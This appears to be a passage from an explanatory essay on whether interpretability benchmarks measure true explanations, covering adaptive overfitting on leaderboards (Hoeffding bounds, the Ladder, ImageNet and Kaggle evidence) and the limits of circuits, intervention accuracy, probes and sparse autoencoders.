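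The study found no benefit from hidden test sets, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had one. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and no analysis could detect that difference. GLUE is better evidence that secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, which is a separate question from whether secrecy prevents adaptive overfitting.

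Benchmarks curated by experts looked more durable than those written by online workers, but they were also younger. Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one that had not saturated despite long exposure. Expert curation may delay saturation, but the study can't show by how much.

### Telling progress from a weak test

The saturation index doesn't show whether programs reached human ability on GLUE, because it would be just as high if five models were stuck at 30%. The diagnostic set is more useful. Between the launch and July 2019, programs closed the gap to the human baseline on the main score and went slightly past it. On the diagnostic set, the best result rose from 0.28 to 0.42, only 27% of the way to the human score of 0.80. The two human scores are not equivalent, since online workers set one and language researchers set the other, and the designers chose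 the diagnostic pairs to be difficult. But a difference this large is hard to explain if the programs had reached human ability.

The advance was still real, because BERT did badly on HANS but better than the older programs on most of it, and pretraining on text became the basis of today's language models. GLUE ranked the methods in roughly the right order but greatly exaggerated their progress. It was therefore reliable enough for a funder deciding which approach to support, but not for a company deciding whether a program understood contracts.

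The second kind of decision matters more for interpretability, because people want to know whether they can trust an explanation of a particular model. Some scores on *MIB* are already close to the ceiling. When a method reaches it, the organisers could ask a separate team to design tests for the shortcut the method seems most likely to use, as McCoy and colleagues did for BERT. If, for example, the method's circuits score 0.95 on the benchmark and 0.90 on the new tests, while random circuits score 0.20 on both, the method has probably found something true about the network. If its circuits score only 0.50 on the new tests and random circuits reach 0.70 on the benchmark, the organisers should replace the benchmark before anyone credits the method with success.

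## Whether repeated testing on one benchmark corrupts its scores

Some high scores on GLUE came from shortcuts, and those scores would hold up on new sentences by the same kind of writer. Adaptive overfitting, by contrast, produces gains that vanish on new items of the same kind, and it can occur long before a benchmark is saturated. Researchers who looked for it in ImageNet and more than a hundred other contests found surprisingly little, despite the textbook warnings. Interpretability may be more vulnerable to it because some of its test sets are tiny.

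### How scores leak information about a test

Suppose $k$ methods exist before anyone sees the test, and a referee scores them all on $n$ independent items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that one method's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of the $k$ methods is at most $k$ times as large. Setting $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a limit on the largest error:

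$$\max_{i \le k} |\hat{a}_i - a_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the true accuracy of method $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is its measured accuracy, and the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of methods has little effect on the limit because it is inside a logarithm. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from one method to 1,000 raises the limit by only about 70%.

The guarantee weakens once entrants use their scores to decide what to submit next. The limit then has to cover every entry that any possible sequence of scores could have led to, including those nobody submitted. If each score leads to one of two next entries, there are 1,023 possible entries over ten rounds and about $10^{301}$ over 1,000. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ in the formula makes the limit grow roughly with $\sqrt{k}$, much faster than $\sqrt{\ln k}$.

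*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows repeated testing can corrupt a benchmark's scores. An entrant who knows nothing about a yes-or-no test submits many sets of random answers. About half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The entrant keeps those and, for each question, submits the answer that most of them gave. Each lucky set agrees with the hidden answers a little more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random sets and 4,000 questions, the combined entry should score about 61% on the test, although it would score 50% on new questions. For 1,000 entries fixed in advance, the limit on the gap between an entry's test score and its true accuracy would be 3.6 points.

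Honest tuning can inflate scores in a similar way. If a team tries 200 settings and combines the 100 that scored best, the combined result's score will reflect luck as well as any real improvements.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives entrants less information. It reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point and a previous best of 80%, an entry that scores 80.6% and one that scores 62% are both reported as 80%. The entrant can't tell them apart, and so can't use small score differences to guide later entries.

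The rule works because a score can't climb by a full point more than about 100 times. However many entries someone submits, nearly all the replies are repeats, and this greatly reduces the number of possible histories that the limit has to cover. The error of the best reported score then grows no faster than

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

up to a constant factor. Under ordinary scoring, the random-answer attack produces an error that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

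The guarantee is still loose. For 1,000 entries on a test of 50,000 items, it allows an error of between 9 and 10 points even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulation of the attack on 4,000 labels. Its error was no larger than one would expect from entries fixed in advance, while ordinary scoring rapidly became less accurate as the number of entries grew.

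They also checked whether the Ladder would disrupt the ranking in a normal contest. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, gave them 1,785 entries from a contest to predict the quality of photographs. They rescored these with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error. The ranking hardly changed. A few neighbours in the top ten swapped places, but most of the top ten were statistically indistinguishable from the leader.

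An entrant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable, but that the number of test items it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This number also grows with the inverse cube of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each place in the ranking instead of to each team, which removes the advantage of extra accounts.

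### ImageNet with new photographs

In most papers, researchers developed and tested their networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public, unlike those of the official test images. By 2019, researchers had been choosing networks by their scores on these images for most of a decade. If adaptive overfitting is a serious danger in practice, it should have appeared on ImageNet.

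Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this corruption in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new set of 10,000 images. They took photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals from the same site, Flickr. Mechanical Turk workers then checked them under nearly the same instructions. Most networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

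| Network | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A fall of this size could have several causes, which Recht and colleagues separate as follows:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

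$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a network's error rates on the original and new images. $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates it would have on an unlimited number of images of each kind. The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two kinds of image, and the third is chance. Chance accounts for about one percentage point at most, since the new set has 10,000 images.

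A network may score lower on new images because it overfitted to the old ones or because the new ones are harder. Comparing a series of networks can help separate the two explanations. Later networks came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so they should have overfitted more and lost more on the new ones. Instead, each point of improvement on the original images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. The best network leads AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original images and by 28.2 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, where each point of improvement corresponded to about 1.7 points on new images. They concluded that the new images were harder and that overfitting was an unlikely explanation.

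The 1.1 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Making a test harder tends to spread out the scores of strong networks, because fewer of them are close to the ceiling, and this could hide some overfitting. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each network has a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The network's accuracy is then

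$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the new images differ only in being harder on average, and AlexNet's fall from 56.5% to 44.0% tells us by how much. The model then predicts that the best network will score about 73.7% on them, and it actually scored 72.2%. The missing 1.5 points could be overfitting, chance, or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images. Even if all of it is overfitting, it is small compared with the 26 points of progress since AlexNet.

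### The dispute over the missing points

Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the original images, so it was unclear why the new ones were harder. They had at least ten workers look at each candidate photograph, and measured how easy it was by the share who agreed that it showed the named object. They chose new images to match the originals on this measure, which averaged 73% for the new set and 71% for the old. They also built an easier set from the images with the highest agreement, which averaged 93%. Networks scored about 2 points higher on that set than on the original images. The choice of photographs could therefore shift accuracy by 14 points, even when every label was correct.

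Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed because a measure based on only ten workers is noisy. They compare it to flipping coins from two piles, one of fair coins and one of coins that always land heads. If you flip each coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads every time, and you will wrongly match them with the rigged ones. The Flickr photographs were mostly less clear than ImageNet's, so a high score for a Flickr photograph was more likely to be due to chance.

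They showed the images to 40 new workers each. On average, 85.2% of the workers selected an original image but only 80.7% selected a new one, so the new images were harder after all. They also repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten, which makes the measure noisier. The fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts.

After correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point average fall remain unexplained. Overfitting or other differences between the two sets of photographs could account for the remainder, and their method can't separate the two. The estimate also depends on the statistical technique, since a simpler one left 4.6 points unexplained. I would treat about 4 points as a rough ceiling on overfitting for a typical network, though overfitting could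 be larger if some other difference made the new images easier and masked part of its effect.

The mistake in the matching closely resembles adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues chose images by a noisy score and then used the same score to judge the match, just as a team might choose a method by its test score and then report that score as its accuracy. Taking a fresh measurement after the selection corrects both mistakes.

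Overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount would also leave the ranking and the slope of 1.1 unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say ruling it out would probably take a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first. ImageNet's makers could have set one aside in 2010, but Recht and colleagues knew of no such set.

### Evidence from Kaggle

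Kaggle's contests do have a second test set of this kind. The organisers usually split the hidden test items at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores during the contest, but their private scores, which decide the winner, stay secret until the end. When the split is random, a method that does consistently better on the public part has probably overfitted to it.

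Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 entries each. The two agreed closely in most contests, and typically differed by less than one percentage point for the best entries.

There were some signs of overfitting. For the four largest contests scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one they saw. Surprisingly large differences were most common among the top 10% of entries and least common among each team's first entry, as one would expect if entries gradually adapted to the public score. But with tens of thousands of test items, even a tiny difference is too large to be chance, so the pattern suggests that some overfitting may have occurred but doesn't show that it did much harm.

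The exceptions matter more for interpretability. Roelofs and colleagues list five accuracy contests in which the public and private scores clearly differed. Three had only 90, 209 and 400 public test items. A fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The fifth cut continuous recordings from a robot into pieces and did not assign them randomly to the public and private test sets.

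By my count from their list, six of the accuracy contests had 400 public items or fewer, and three of those six are among the exceptions, compared with only two of the more than twenty contests known to have larger test sets. A small test set therefore makes trouble more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since even a contest with just 50 public items is not among the exceptions. A gap between public and private scores on a small test also doesn't prove overfitting. If a method is right 80% of the time, its scores on 90 public and 210 private items will typically differ by about 5 points by chance alone.

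Kaggle may also understate the danger of repeated testing on other leaderboards. Its entrants know that the private score decides the prize, so they have a strong reason to distrust small gains in the public score. Someone who wants to publish a leading score on a permanent leaderboard doesn't have that reason.

### Why the damage was small

Recht and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lack of overfitting. One is that researchers behave as if they were using the Ladder. If they adopt a new method only when it clearly beats the old one, very little information about the test items influences what they do next. Blum and Hardt suggested the same thing in 2015.

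The other explanation is that researchers choose from a much smaller range of methods than the theory allows for. The random-answer attack needs entries that differ from one another in arbitrary ways, but entrants train networks by similar procedures on the same images, and the networks make many of the same mistakes. A lucky or unlucky choice of test images then raises or lowers all their scores together, which doesn't change the ranking. For example, two networks that are each right 80% of the time would differ on 32% of images if their errors were independent. Chance would then shift the gap between their scores by about 0.25 points on a test of 50,000 images. If they differed on only 10% of images, the shift would be about 0.14 points.

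ImageNet also has a thousand categories, so a random guess is right only 0.1% of the time, and each score reveals less about the correct answers than a score on a yes-or-no test would.

Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little evidence for preferring one of their explanations over the other. If the explanation is careful behaviour, interpretability researchers can imitate it. If it is the similarity of the networks, the protection could disappear when researchers start trying very different methods, as they should in a young field.

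### The size of interpretability tests

Interpretability benchmarks have far fewer test items than ImageNet. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,000 private test items for MIB's version of the Mary-and-John task and 50 for MIB's simplest multiple-choice task. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with about 240 planned test instances to predict whether a model's correct answer to a mathematics problem is robust. For each test, the table shows the result of the formula for entries fixed in advance, with $\delta = 0.05$.

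| Test set | Items | Limit for one entry | Limit for 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 50,000 | 0.6 points | 1 point |
| MIB, Mary-and-John task | 1,000 | 4 points | 7 points |
| AIMO challenge, as planned | 240 | 9 points | 15 points |
| MIB, multiple-choice task | 50 | 19 points | 33 points |

These are worst cases, and actual errors will usually be much smaller. But on 50 items, luck can greatly inflate the best score even if nobody adapts to the scores. Suppose 1,000 equally good methods are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The best of them would probably get 48 of the 50 items right and appear 96% accurate. On 50,000 items, the best would score about 80.6%.

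The table also shows that having few items is a bigger problem than reuse for the smallest tests. Even a single entry on the 50-item test has a limit of 19 points. MIB had received only ten methods by the end of the 2025 shared task, so at present its small number of items is a greater risk than its number of entrants. Entrants can also test ideas on a separate public test set, and they learn about the private one only by uploading a finished entry.

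The formula doesn't apply directly to MIB's circuit scores, because it assumes that each item contributes a number between 0 and 1, as it does for accuracy. If the contributions covered a range of width $R$, the limit would be $R$ times as large. MIB's circuit scores come from faithfulness, which is a ratio of averages with no fixed maximum. Some entries in the shared task scored above 2, and some above 3, on one of its two measures. So the limits of 7 points for 1,000 items and 33 points for 50 items apply when the score is an accuracy, and are of little use for estimating the error in a circuit score.

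For the AIMO challenge, 15 points is too optimistic because the 240 instances come from combining 30 problems with at least eight models. If one problem is easy to vary without confusing anybody, most of the eight models will probably be robust on it, and a method that detects this gets several instances right at once. If methods always get all eight instances of a problem right or all eight wrong, the test has only 30 independent items and the limit for 1,000 entries is 42 points. The brain-recording contest on Kaggle had the same weakness, since its thousands of items came from seven people. Štefánik and colleagues plan to calculate margins of error by resampling test examples, but the margins will probably be too narrow unless they resample whole problems instead.

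Because the challenge uses yes-or-no answers, entrants can also learn about the correct answers from their scores. The organisers plan to show results on the private test in real time. If the 240 answers were evenly balanced, someone who submitted 100 sets of random answers and combined the higher-scoring ones could expect to score about 64%. One of the organisers' baselines, which uses a model's internal values, reached about 58% on a validation sample. Štefánik and colleagues limit the number of submissions and require a technical report from ranked teams, so a deliberate attack of this kind is unlikely to succeed. Ordinary tuning against the live scores is harder to control, and the Ladder would be an easy protection to add.

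I don't think ImageNet's record carries over to tests this small. The habits that protected ImageNet may well exist in interpretability too, since several of the methods submitted to MIB are variations on one technique and probably share many errors. But ImageNet's validation set is 50 times as large as the next biggest test in the table and 1,000 times as large as the smallest. Public and private scores also disagreed most often in the Kaggle contests that most resemble these small tests.

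### A replication for interpretability

MIB's organisers could run a cleaner replication than the one on ImageNet. Mary-and-John sentences come from templates, so a program can produce 10,000 new ones of the same kind. The organisers could then rescore every submitted circuit on the new sentences. If later entries lost more than earlier ones, that would be good evidence of adaptive overfitting. If all the entries kept their scores to within sampling error, the organisers could rule out even the uniform overfitting that the ImageNet replication might have missed.

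They would need to take the new sentences from the same list of names as the private test. Arad and colleagues explain that the private test uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This is a good check on whether a circuit works for unfamiliar names, but a drop from the public to the private score could then come from the new names rather than from overfitting.

Replicating the 50-item task would reveal little about any single method, because the method's old score is so uncertain. If a method is right 80% of the time, chance typically shifts that score by nearly 6 points, and testing the method on more new items wouldn't reduce this error. Replacing the test would be better. Its questions ask for the colour of an object that the prompt has just described, so new ones should be easy to generate. With 5,000 of them, the limit for 1,000 entries would fall from 33 points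 to about 3.

Experts have to write new olympiad problems, so the AIMO challenge can't grow as easily. Its organisers could still compare each team's first and last entries on a second batch of 30 unseen problems. If the last entries beat the first by 10 points on the original problems and by 9 on the new ones, repeated testing on the live leaderboard would have inflated the gains only slightly. With so few problems, the organisers would need to see this across many teams before relying on it.

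## Whether interpretability has correct answers to score against

A larger test set makes a score more precise, but this doesn't help if the score doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. ImageNet's organisers paid online workers to label images. Interpretability researchers can't get correct answers this way, so designers of interpretability benchmarks use substitutes for labels. Some build networks whose mechanism they chose, and others use tests that need only the network's own behaviour.

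### Substitutes for labels

Correct answers are most certain for networks that are compiled from code instead of trained. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A programmer might write code that computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far were "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. A researcher can run an interpretability method on the weights and compare the result with the code.

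*Tracr* acknowledges that compiled networks are inefficient and unrealistic, and that nobody is likely to ever compile a full language model. The compiler also gives each variable its own place in the internal vector, which makes these networks unusually tidy, and a method might succeed on them only because of that.

*InterpBench* (2024) uses less tidy networks. Its designers trained 85 transformers to behave like Tracr programs and one to contain a simplified Mary-and-John circuit. They first decided which parts of each network should hold each variable of the program. During training, they swapped the output of one of these parts between two inputs, and penalised the network if its answer differed from the program's answer after the same swap. They also swapped the outputs of parts outside the chosen circuit and penalised any change in the answer. The weights therefore come from ordinary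 training methods, but the designers know which parts compute the answer.

Penalizing influence from parts outside the intended circuit makes the correct answer more certain, but it also makes the network less typical. It probably leaves less room for backups like the heads that take over name-copying in GPT-2 small. The networks are also small. The one trained on the Mary-and-John task has 24 attention heads, while GPT-2 small has 144.

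Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND in 2023 to test descriptions instead of circuits. It contains more than 2,000 functions that its designers wrote or specified, some on numbers and others on text. The interpreter, usually a language model, chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes a description, which the benchmark compares with the real function. Language models tended to find a function's general rule but miss exceptions, such as a short interval where the formula doesn't hold. The task resembles describing a neuron from the texts that activate it, but it doesn't test whether the interpreter can work out how a network computes the function.

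RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, uses facts as its known answers, such as that Paris is in Europe and its people speak French. To test a featurizer meant to isolate the part of a language model's internal vector that holds a city's continent, researchers replace that part of the vector for Paris with the corresponding part for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that Parisians speak French. RAVEL averages the success rate for changing the intended fact and the success rate for leaving the others alone. A method that changes nothing scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for an average of 50%, so only a score well above 50% is good evidence that a method works.

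RAVEL's facts are certain, but nobody knows whether the model stores a city's continent and language separately. A low score could therefore mean either that the featurizer is bad or that the model doesn't store the two facts separately.

The remaining option is to intervene on an ordinary network and check whether the explanation predicts what happens, as Wang and colleagues did with their 26 heads. This works on any model whose weights researchers have, and most circuit research relies on it.

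| Source of answers | What researchers know | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracr* | Every step of the computation and its location | Whether a method also works on trained weights |
| *InterpBench* | Which parts hold each variable | Whether a method copes with backups and overlapping parts |
| FIND | What the function returns for any input | How a network would compute it |
| RAVEL | Which answers should change after a swap | Whether the model stores the facts separately |
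| Interventions on an ordinary network | What the network does after each change | Whether a different explanation predicts the same changes |

Researchers are less certain about more realistic networks. They know everything about compiled networks, which nobody would use in practice, but they know only how GPT-2 small responds to the interventions they have tried. This problem is more serious if many different explanations fit the same responses.

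### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could do this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either holds.

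They tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. They then looked for logical operations, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activity of each neuron in a circuit. They found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements, some for each algorithm, in which swapping values between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted.

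As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search left out the densest circuits. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced that number, up to about four operations.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has four possible inputs and a yes-or-no output, so a wrong circuit can easily pass. A circuit in a language model has to favour the right word among tens of thousands. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network, but that network's task is also yes-or-no, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones.

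In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, copy a sequence. After "A B C D", some other text, and then "A B C", the model should continue with "D". They filled the sequences with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set. For each of the five sets, an automatic method extracted three circuits from each model by removing connections that made little difference, giving 75 circuits in all.

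The models seemed to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, even though the circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections. The extra connections also helped with words from the other frequency bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits. The tests could have missed very small differences between bands, but they detected a known difference in all six small networks used as a check, which the researchers had trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue.

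A benchmark that scored circuits by their overlap with one reference circuit would therefore mark down many that work equally well. Organisers could instead compare entries with the core that these circuits share, or check whether one circuit can replace another without changing the behaviour.

They would also have to decide what counts as part of a circuit. If a circuit includes one connection from an attention head, a lenient test keeps all of that head's outgoing connections, while a strict test keeps only the selected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the lenient test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

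Better interventions can sometimes reduce the number of explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network takes an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, copies it to two places, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only $A$ always gives the right answer, and so does a circuit with only $B$. The two circuits are equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation.

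Now suppose a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0. The network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only $B$ mattered. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves the explanation with both copies. Here the researcher knew where the two pathways were, but in a large network, finding the interventions that separate rival explanations is an unsolved problem.

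### When the mapping does the work

Researchers who start with a proposed algorithm need a way to find its variables inside the network. They usually train an alignment map, $\phi$, which re-expresses an internal vector so that each variable of the algorithm has its own entries. They run the network on a base input and a source input, which give the vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$. They then replace one variable's entries in $\phi(h_b)$ with those from $\phi(h_s)$, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm:

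$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[y_i^{\text{network}} = y_i^{\text{algorithm}}\right]$$

A high IIA requires the algorithm to predict the effects of interventions as well as ordinary answers. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it provides no evidence for the algorithm if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that some internal state at each layer leads to each possible output.

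The proof works because a powerful enough map can recover both inputs from the internal vectors, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and construct a vector that makes the network output that answer. The network only stores the inputs and produces the output determined by that vector, while the map does the computation in between.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one on networks with random weights. One task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. Their most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% on a small random network, where guessing would give about 50%. On Mary-and-John sentences, IIA reached 100% on random Pythia models. These models had learned nothing, so they could not have been carrying out the algorithm.

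In one exception to this pattern, the proposed algorithm copied the first input and worked out the answer from that, and IIA stayed near 50% even with complex maps. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small. In practice, a map can fit a false algorithm only with enough capacity and training, and some false algorithms are harder to fit than others.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the internal vector but not perform complicated calculations on it. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA even before the model was trained. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end, as one would hope of a valid measure.

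A linear map will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points to small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. That evidence suggests that allowing only linear maps would miss little, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would have missed non-linear variables.

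### Explanations of random networks

The most direct way to test whether a false explanation can score well is to use a network with nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal values. If a probe can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using one layer's values, researchers often conclude that the layer represents sentiment.

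The study trained such probes on every layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences, and repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network, $T_b$ its accuracy on the $b$-th random copy, and $B$ the number of copies, the estimated probability of so high a score from a random network is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

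With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different internal values, and a probe can learn which values go with favourable reviews, so the knowledge of sentiment comes from the probe rather than the network. In a second experiment, on parts of speech such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

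A third experiment shows that some probe results survive the control. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's internal values. The model's initial word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. Training therefore improved the model's representation of geography, but much of what the probe found was already in the word vectors.

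Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) first tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of these features, although the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The paper then compared ordinary autoencoders on real networks with versions whose feature directions or activity were fixed at random.

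| Test | Random baseline | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the network's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The trained autoencoders may have a small real advantage on two of these tests. But someone who saw only their score of 0.90, and not the 0.87 for random features, would think training had found meaningful features.

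### Whether controls repair the score

Defenders of intervention scores can reply that each of these failures suggests a specific control. A benchmark organiser could subtract the score of a random network, test on unfamiliar inputs, and allow only linear maps.

Random baselines take little compute and are clearly worth having. They show whether a score depends on what the network learned, but not which of two explanations of the same trained network is correct. In the example with two copies of the input, both one-part circuits match the network perfectly, so both would easily beat a random baseline. The choice of baseline also matters. Randomizing all of a network's weights tests whether training contributed anything, while randomizing all but the word vectors tests whether the later layers did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls protection against such false discoveries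 a low bar.

Testing on unfamiliar inputs is a stricter control. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the Mary-and-John experiment with test names that had not appeared in training, the non-linear map's IIA fell to a low level. The map had apparently memorised how to handle particular names. A private test with new names, like MIB's, would detect this memorisation.

The linear restriction is weaker than it looked. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false explanations that pass intervention tests even with rotations, the simplest kind of linear map. In its hypothetical example, a language model correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone then adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

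Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and that the model's direction for number is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The vector for "The man next to the counter" is then $h_b = (-2, -1)$, and the vector for "The woman next to the counter" is $h_s = (2, -1)$. A researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal between the two directions:

$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot u\big)\,u, \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

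This gives $h' = (0, 1)$. The value along the number direction has changed from singular to plural, so the model now writes "are". The swap makes it appear that the subject's gender controls the verb, although the gender neuron is not connected to anything. The diagonal direction reads the difference between the sentences from the gender neuron and writes it to the number direction.

In this case we can rule out the false explanation from the model's ordinary behaviour, because the model writes "is" after both sentences when nobody intervenes. That check can't distinguish between explanations that all predict the right ordinary answers, as different methods of adding two numbers do. Hiding some of the nouns probably wouldn't help either, since the gender neuron and the number direction would respond to new nouns as they do to familiar ones.

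The researchers report that a standard search finds such features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their linear maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Whether a particular case counts as false depends on whether the two directions operate independently in the model, which they admit is hard to define. Some researchers argue that an intervention can be useful even if it relies on a pathway the network doesn't normally use, because it can still predict and control the output. But prediction and control aren't enough for a benchmark meant to reward true explanations.

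The controls therefore make the score better evidence, but not proof. With random baselines and hidden names, a benchmark can reject many bad explanations. Its organisers would also need interventions that test whether the network itself passes information along the proposed route in order to reject parasites.

### What different kinds of evidence support

Benchmark designers could also make weaker claims about what their scores show. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causality and interpretability, sets out which claims each kind of evidence supports. Mueller, its second author, led the work on *MIB*. The paper's main example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

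If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher can conclude that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that the model uses it. If changing those activations makes the model refuse more often, the researcher can conclude that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested. There may still be other mechanisms for refusal, and the change may not work against a new jailbreak.

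A stronger claim is about a single case, for example that a particular internal change would have made a model refuse a harmful request it had complied with. Joshi and colleagues call this a counterfactual claim. They argue that average effects over many prompts can't establish it, and that extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the parts of the network affect one another.

By this standard, a circuit's faithfulness score supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour on the tested prompts when the rest of the network is disabled in a certain way. It doesn't support the claim that the circuit is necessary for the behaviour, or that no other circuit could produce it. The loss recovered by a sparse autoencoder is only weak evidence about whether its individual features are real.

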